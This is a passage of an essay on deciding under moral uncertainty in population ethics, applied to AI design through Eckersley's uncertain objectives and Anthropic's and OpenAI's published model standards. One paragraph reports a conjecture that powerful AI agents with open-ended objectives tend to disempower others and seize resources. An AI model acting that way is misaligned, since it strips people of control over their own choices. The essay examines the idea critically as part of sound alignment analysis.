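Ruth could avoid exchange rates by acting on whichever theory she finds most likely. With 99 percent of her credence in the average view, she would choose A whatever the size of Z. This looks reasonable at 99 percent, but much less so if her most likely theory has only 10 percent of her credence, because she might then pick an option that she is 90 percent sure is much worse than another.

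The rule also depends on how she counts theories. Versions of the average view differ over, for example, whether to average across whole lives or years of life, and whether to include the dead. If Ruth divides her 99 percent equally among a hundred versions, each gets 0.99 percent, and the total view becomes her favourite. She would then switch from A to Z without changing her mind about either view.

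If she followed the average view, she would also have to add a billion tormented people to A rather than 10 billion people with good lives at welfare 50. Averaging across theories doesn't avoid this result, at least with the numbers used so far. At the rate of 10 billion, she would need a credence of just over 10 percent in the total view for averaging to favor adding the good lives.

A third proposal is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. If the delegates only vote, Ruth's 99 delegates for the average view outvote the one for the total view every time. Splitting the average view into versions no longer matters, because the delegates for all the versions would vote together on A and Z. If the delegates can also bargain, the delegate for the total view could give way on most questions in return for support on the few that matter most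 on that view, such as the risk of extinction.

This is probably closer to how thoughtful people treat a minority opinion of their own. But bargaining requires some account of how much each delegate would give up for a concession. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects that parliaments contain a version of the exchange-rate problem and don't escape the impossibility theorems in population ethics. A parliament that only votes avoids the exchange-rate problem, but its decisions don't take into account what is at stake.

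### Eckersley's case against a single exact objective

Eckersley applies the impossibility theorems to the design of AI systems in general. Most AI systems pursue an objective that ranks every outcome against every other, but the theorems appear to show that no such ranking of populations is consistent with all of our strong ethical intuitions. A system with an exact objective must therefore violate at least one of these intuitions, whether or not its designers notice.

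Eckersley thinks this already matters for software that helps to allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests or money, since those decisions trade off how long people live, how well they live and how many children they have. The theorems also apply to the measure Britain's National Health Service uses, which values each year of life by its quality. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because supervisors will compare outcomes in pairs and their judgments will contain the same conflicts. Some philosophers, such as Huemer, would accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible at present to build any of them into a high-stakes system, given so much uncertainty and no political agreement.

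He instead proposes putting uncertainty into the ranking itself. In one version, the system can report that two outcomes are incomparable because a person is torn between them. Designers usually treat a supervisor's failure to choose as ignorance or indifference, and being torn is different from both.

Eckersley proves that one such gap is never enough. Ruth judges that A+ is better than A, that Z is better than A+, and that A is better than Z. If the system marks only the comparison between A and Z as uncertain, the other two judgements still imply that Z is better than A, so it has to mark at least two of the three as uncertain.

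In the other version, the system assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Suppose it gives a third each to three orders, listed from best world to worst: Z, A+, A; A, Z, A+; and A+, A, Z. Each of Ruth's three judgements holds in two of the orders, so the system is two-thirds confident in each judgement. It can't be more confident than that in all three at once, because every consistent order breaks at least one. The chances of breaking them therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one chance must be a third or more. For a circle of *n* judgements, Eckersley's limit is 1/*n*.

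The system then needs a rule for acting. One rule he suggests is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. With all three worlds available, each is best in exactly one order, so the system asks. But if it meets the worlds two at a time and the required margin is small, it will repeat Ruth's circle, swapping A for A+, A+ for Z, and Z for A, with two-thirds confidence at every step.

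The proposal would let a system represent Ruth as torn rather than indifferent, and recognise when its objective is unreliable. It gives the system much less guidance on what to do in those cases. Eckersley lists options including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, but concedes that none is ideal. Asking for supervision won't help much if the supervisor is Ruth. If designers attach scores to the possible rankings and have the system maximise the average score, they have given it a single exact objective again.

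Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of goals. The first claim is easier to believe than the second. An agent that doesn't know which ranking is right may still want to control as many resources as possible, because they would be useful under any ranking.

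### The value of waiting

If Ruth can postpone the decision, she may do better than she would by following any of these rules. Suppose she now scores A at 10 and Z at 3, and thinks reflection is equally likely to leave those scores unchanged or to change them to 4 for A and 12 for Z. Averaging the two possibilities, choosing A now is worth 7 and choosing Z now is worth 7.5. If she waits and then takes whichever world she scores higher, she gets 10 or 12, an average of 11. The difference of 3.5 is the option value of waiting, and she should be willing to wait if the delay reduces the value of the outcome by no more than that.

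The calculation assumes that her later scores are better evidence of what she wants. If reflection would replace her values rather than reveal them, she might reasonably judge the result by her current scores. Choosing A today would then be worth 10, while waiting would be worth 6.5 on average, because she would choose A half the time and Z the other half. Waiting is therefore risky for someone who expects to be talked out of her values, though it is a good policy for someone who thinks she is discovering them. The calculation also treats the two sets of scores as comparable, so it faces the exchange-rate problem again.

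Delay also has ordinary drawbacks. As Greaves and Ord put it, even inaction is an action in the relevant sense. A couple in their forties who keep postponing a decision about a third child may end up without one because they waited too long. If Ruth's panel misses Friday, the old forecast stays in use, with whatever value it gives to additional lives. How bad a delay is also depends on the theory. On the total view, every happy person who fails to exist because of the delay is a loss, while on the average view the same delay may involve no loss.

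In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, and then spend a long time reflecting on what future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. On the total view, delaying the settlement of space matters because so many lives are at stake, but the loss may be a small fraction of the total value. In Greaves and Ord's calculation, each settlement lasts 200,000 years on average. If a century of reflection shortened that period by a century, it would reduce the value by one part in 2,000, and ten thousand years would reduce it by 5 percent. Even someone committed to the total view should accept those losses if reflection made a good outcome appreciably more likely.

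The harder problem is political, because someone would have to stop impatient groups from settling other planets while the reflection lasted, and anyone strong enough to do that could also decide how it ended. People would also keep having children, so they would need working answers to questions about population from the start. A long reflection could postpone the choice between worlds like A and Z, but governments would still make many smaller choices of the same kind.

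### When another question isn't worth asking

A system acting for Ruth might ask her again before it does anything. Whether it should ask depends on whether her answer could change what it does.

Suppose the system thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she would settle on A after good reflection. If it acts now, it will choose A and be right 60 percent of the time. If it can first ask a question that reveals her settled view with 80 percent accuracy, an answer of "Z" raises the probability that she would settle on Z from 40 to about 73 percent, so the system switches. Following her answers would make it right 80 percent of the time, which is worth a fair amount of effort. If the question is only 55 percent accurate, A remains slightly more likely even after she answers "Z". The system would then choose A whatever she said, so asking would waste her time.

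How much a question reveals depends on why she is undecided. Another hour of thought may be enough if she hasn't finished her reasoning, but not if she is torn or has no determinate preference. The calculation also assumes that asking doesn't change the view she would settle on, but her answer to a tenth question about Z may reflect the effect of the first nine.

When further questions are no longer useful, the system can still leave the choice to Ruth. If she commits to one world, the system should record that as a commitment, not a preference, and it shouldn't assume she would decide the same way about other populations.

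### Norms for an assistant

All of these methods try to serve Ruth's preferences, or the moral truth, while both are in doubt. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues instead that an AI system serving one person in a particular role should meet the standards appropriate to that role, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. People's comparisons of chatbot replies still matter as data about those standards. A rater who marks one reply as less harmful is applying a criterion, and on this account it is a mistake to treat her marks as evidence of a "true reward function" in her head.

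The proposal fits Ruth's situation well. When a client can't decide how to divide his estate, a solicitor explains the options, makes sure nobody is pressuring him, and drafts a will he can change later. She doesn't estimate his utility function. An assistant could treat Ruth much the same way, and Huemer and a defender of A could probably agree on how it should behave, even though they would never agree about Z.

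People can agree about roles more easily than about populations, but standards for a role cover how to help more than what to choose. Anyone who allocates hospital budgets or produces Ruth's forecast still has to put a value on additional lives, which is what people disagree about. Somebody also has to write the standards. In a commentary on Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, Lawfare asks whose ethics the company has chosen, and describes its values as those of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies, with the autonomous individual at the centre. People from other traditions might expect a good adviser to consult Ruth's family or defer to her elders.

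### What two developers ask of their models

Two of the largest AI companies have written standards of this kind. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubts that an idealised self can settle our values for us, wrote significant parts of it. Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions as humbly as it would open empirical ones, and to spread its confidence over several views instead of adopting a fixed framework. It also asks Claude to keep its opinions on contested political and social questions to itself by default, as a professional would.

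Anthropic wants Claude to be more conservative in action than in thought. Claude should keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, and should treat a conclusion that clashes badly with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing each step seems. A system that followed this rule would not start turning A into Z just because it could find no flaw in Huemer's premises. Huemer could object that the rule protects exactly the intuition he wants people to give up. The rule is still easy to defend for a system that might be wrong, since it limits what Claude does but leaves Claude free to discuss the argument.

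Anthropic wants Claude to help people reflect in ways they would endorse, and to be suspicious of any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This would count against a system that chose the gradual presentation to persuade Ruth to accept Z and didn't tell her about that choice.

OpenAI revised its standards, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five basic values is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

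*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage closest to Ruth's problem. In it, OpenAI warns that a model weakens human agency if it decides for itself what a person truly wants or which path later generations ought to take. The model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, and it may raise these things with her, for example when she is about to send an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. A system that accurately predicted Ruth's view after a year of reflection could therefore tell her the prediction, but it couldn't act as though she had already chosen.

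Mowshowitz supports much of the revision but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Ruth's forecast would be difficult if she told an assistant to fill in the value of additional lives, send the document and stop asking questions. Following her instructions would mean picking a number, but respect for her agency is a reason to hand the choice back to her. The assistant could run the forecast with several values and show her which recommendations stay the same. Greaves and Ord point out that theories sometimes agree on a practical question for different reasons. For example, if living standards keep rising, future generations raise both average and total welfare, so the average and total views both favour humanity's survival. Where the recommendations differ, Ruth still has to choose a value by Friday or tell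 the panel that she can't.
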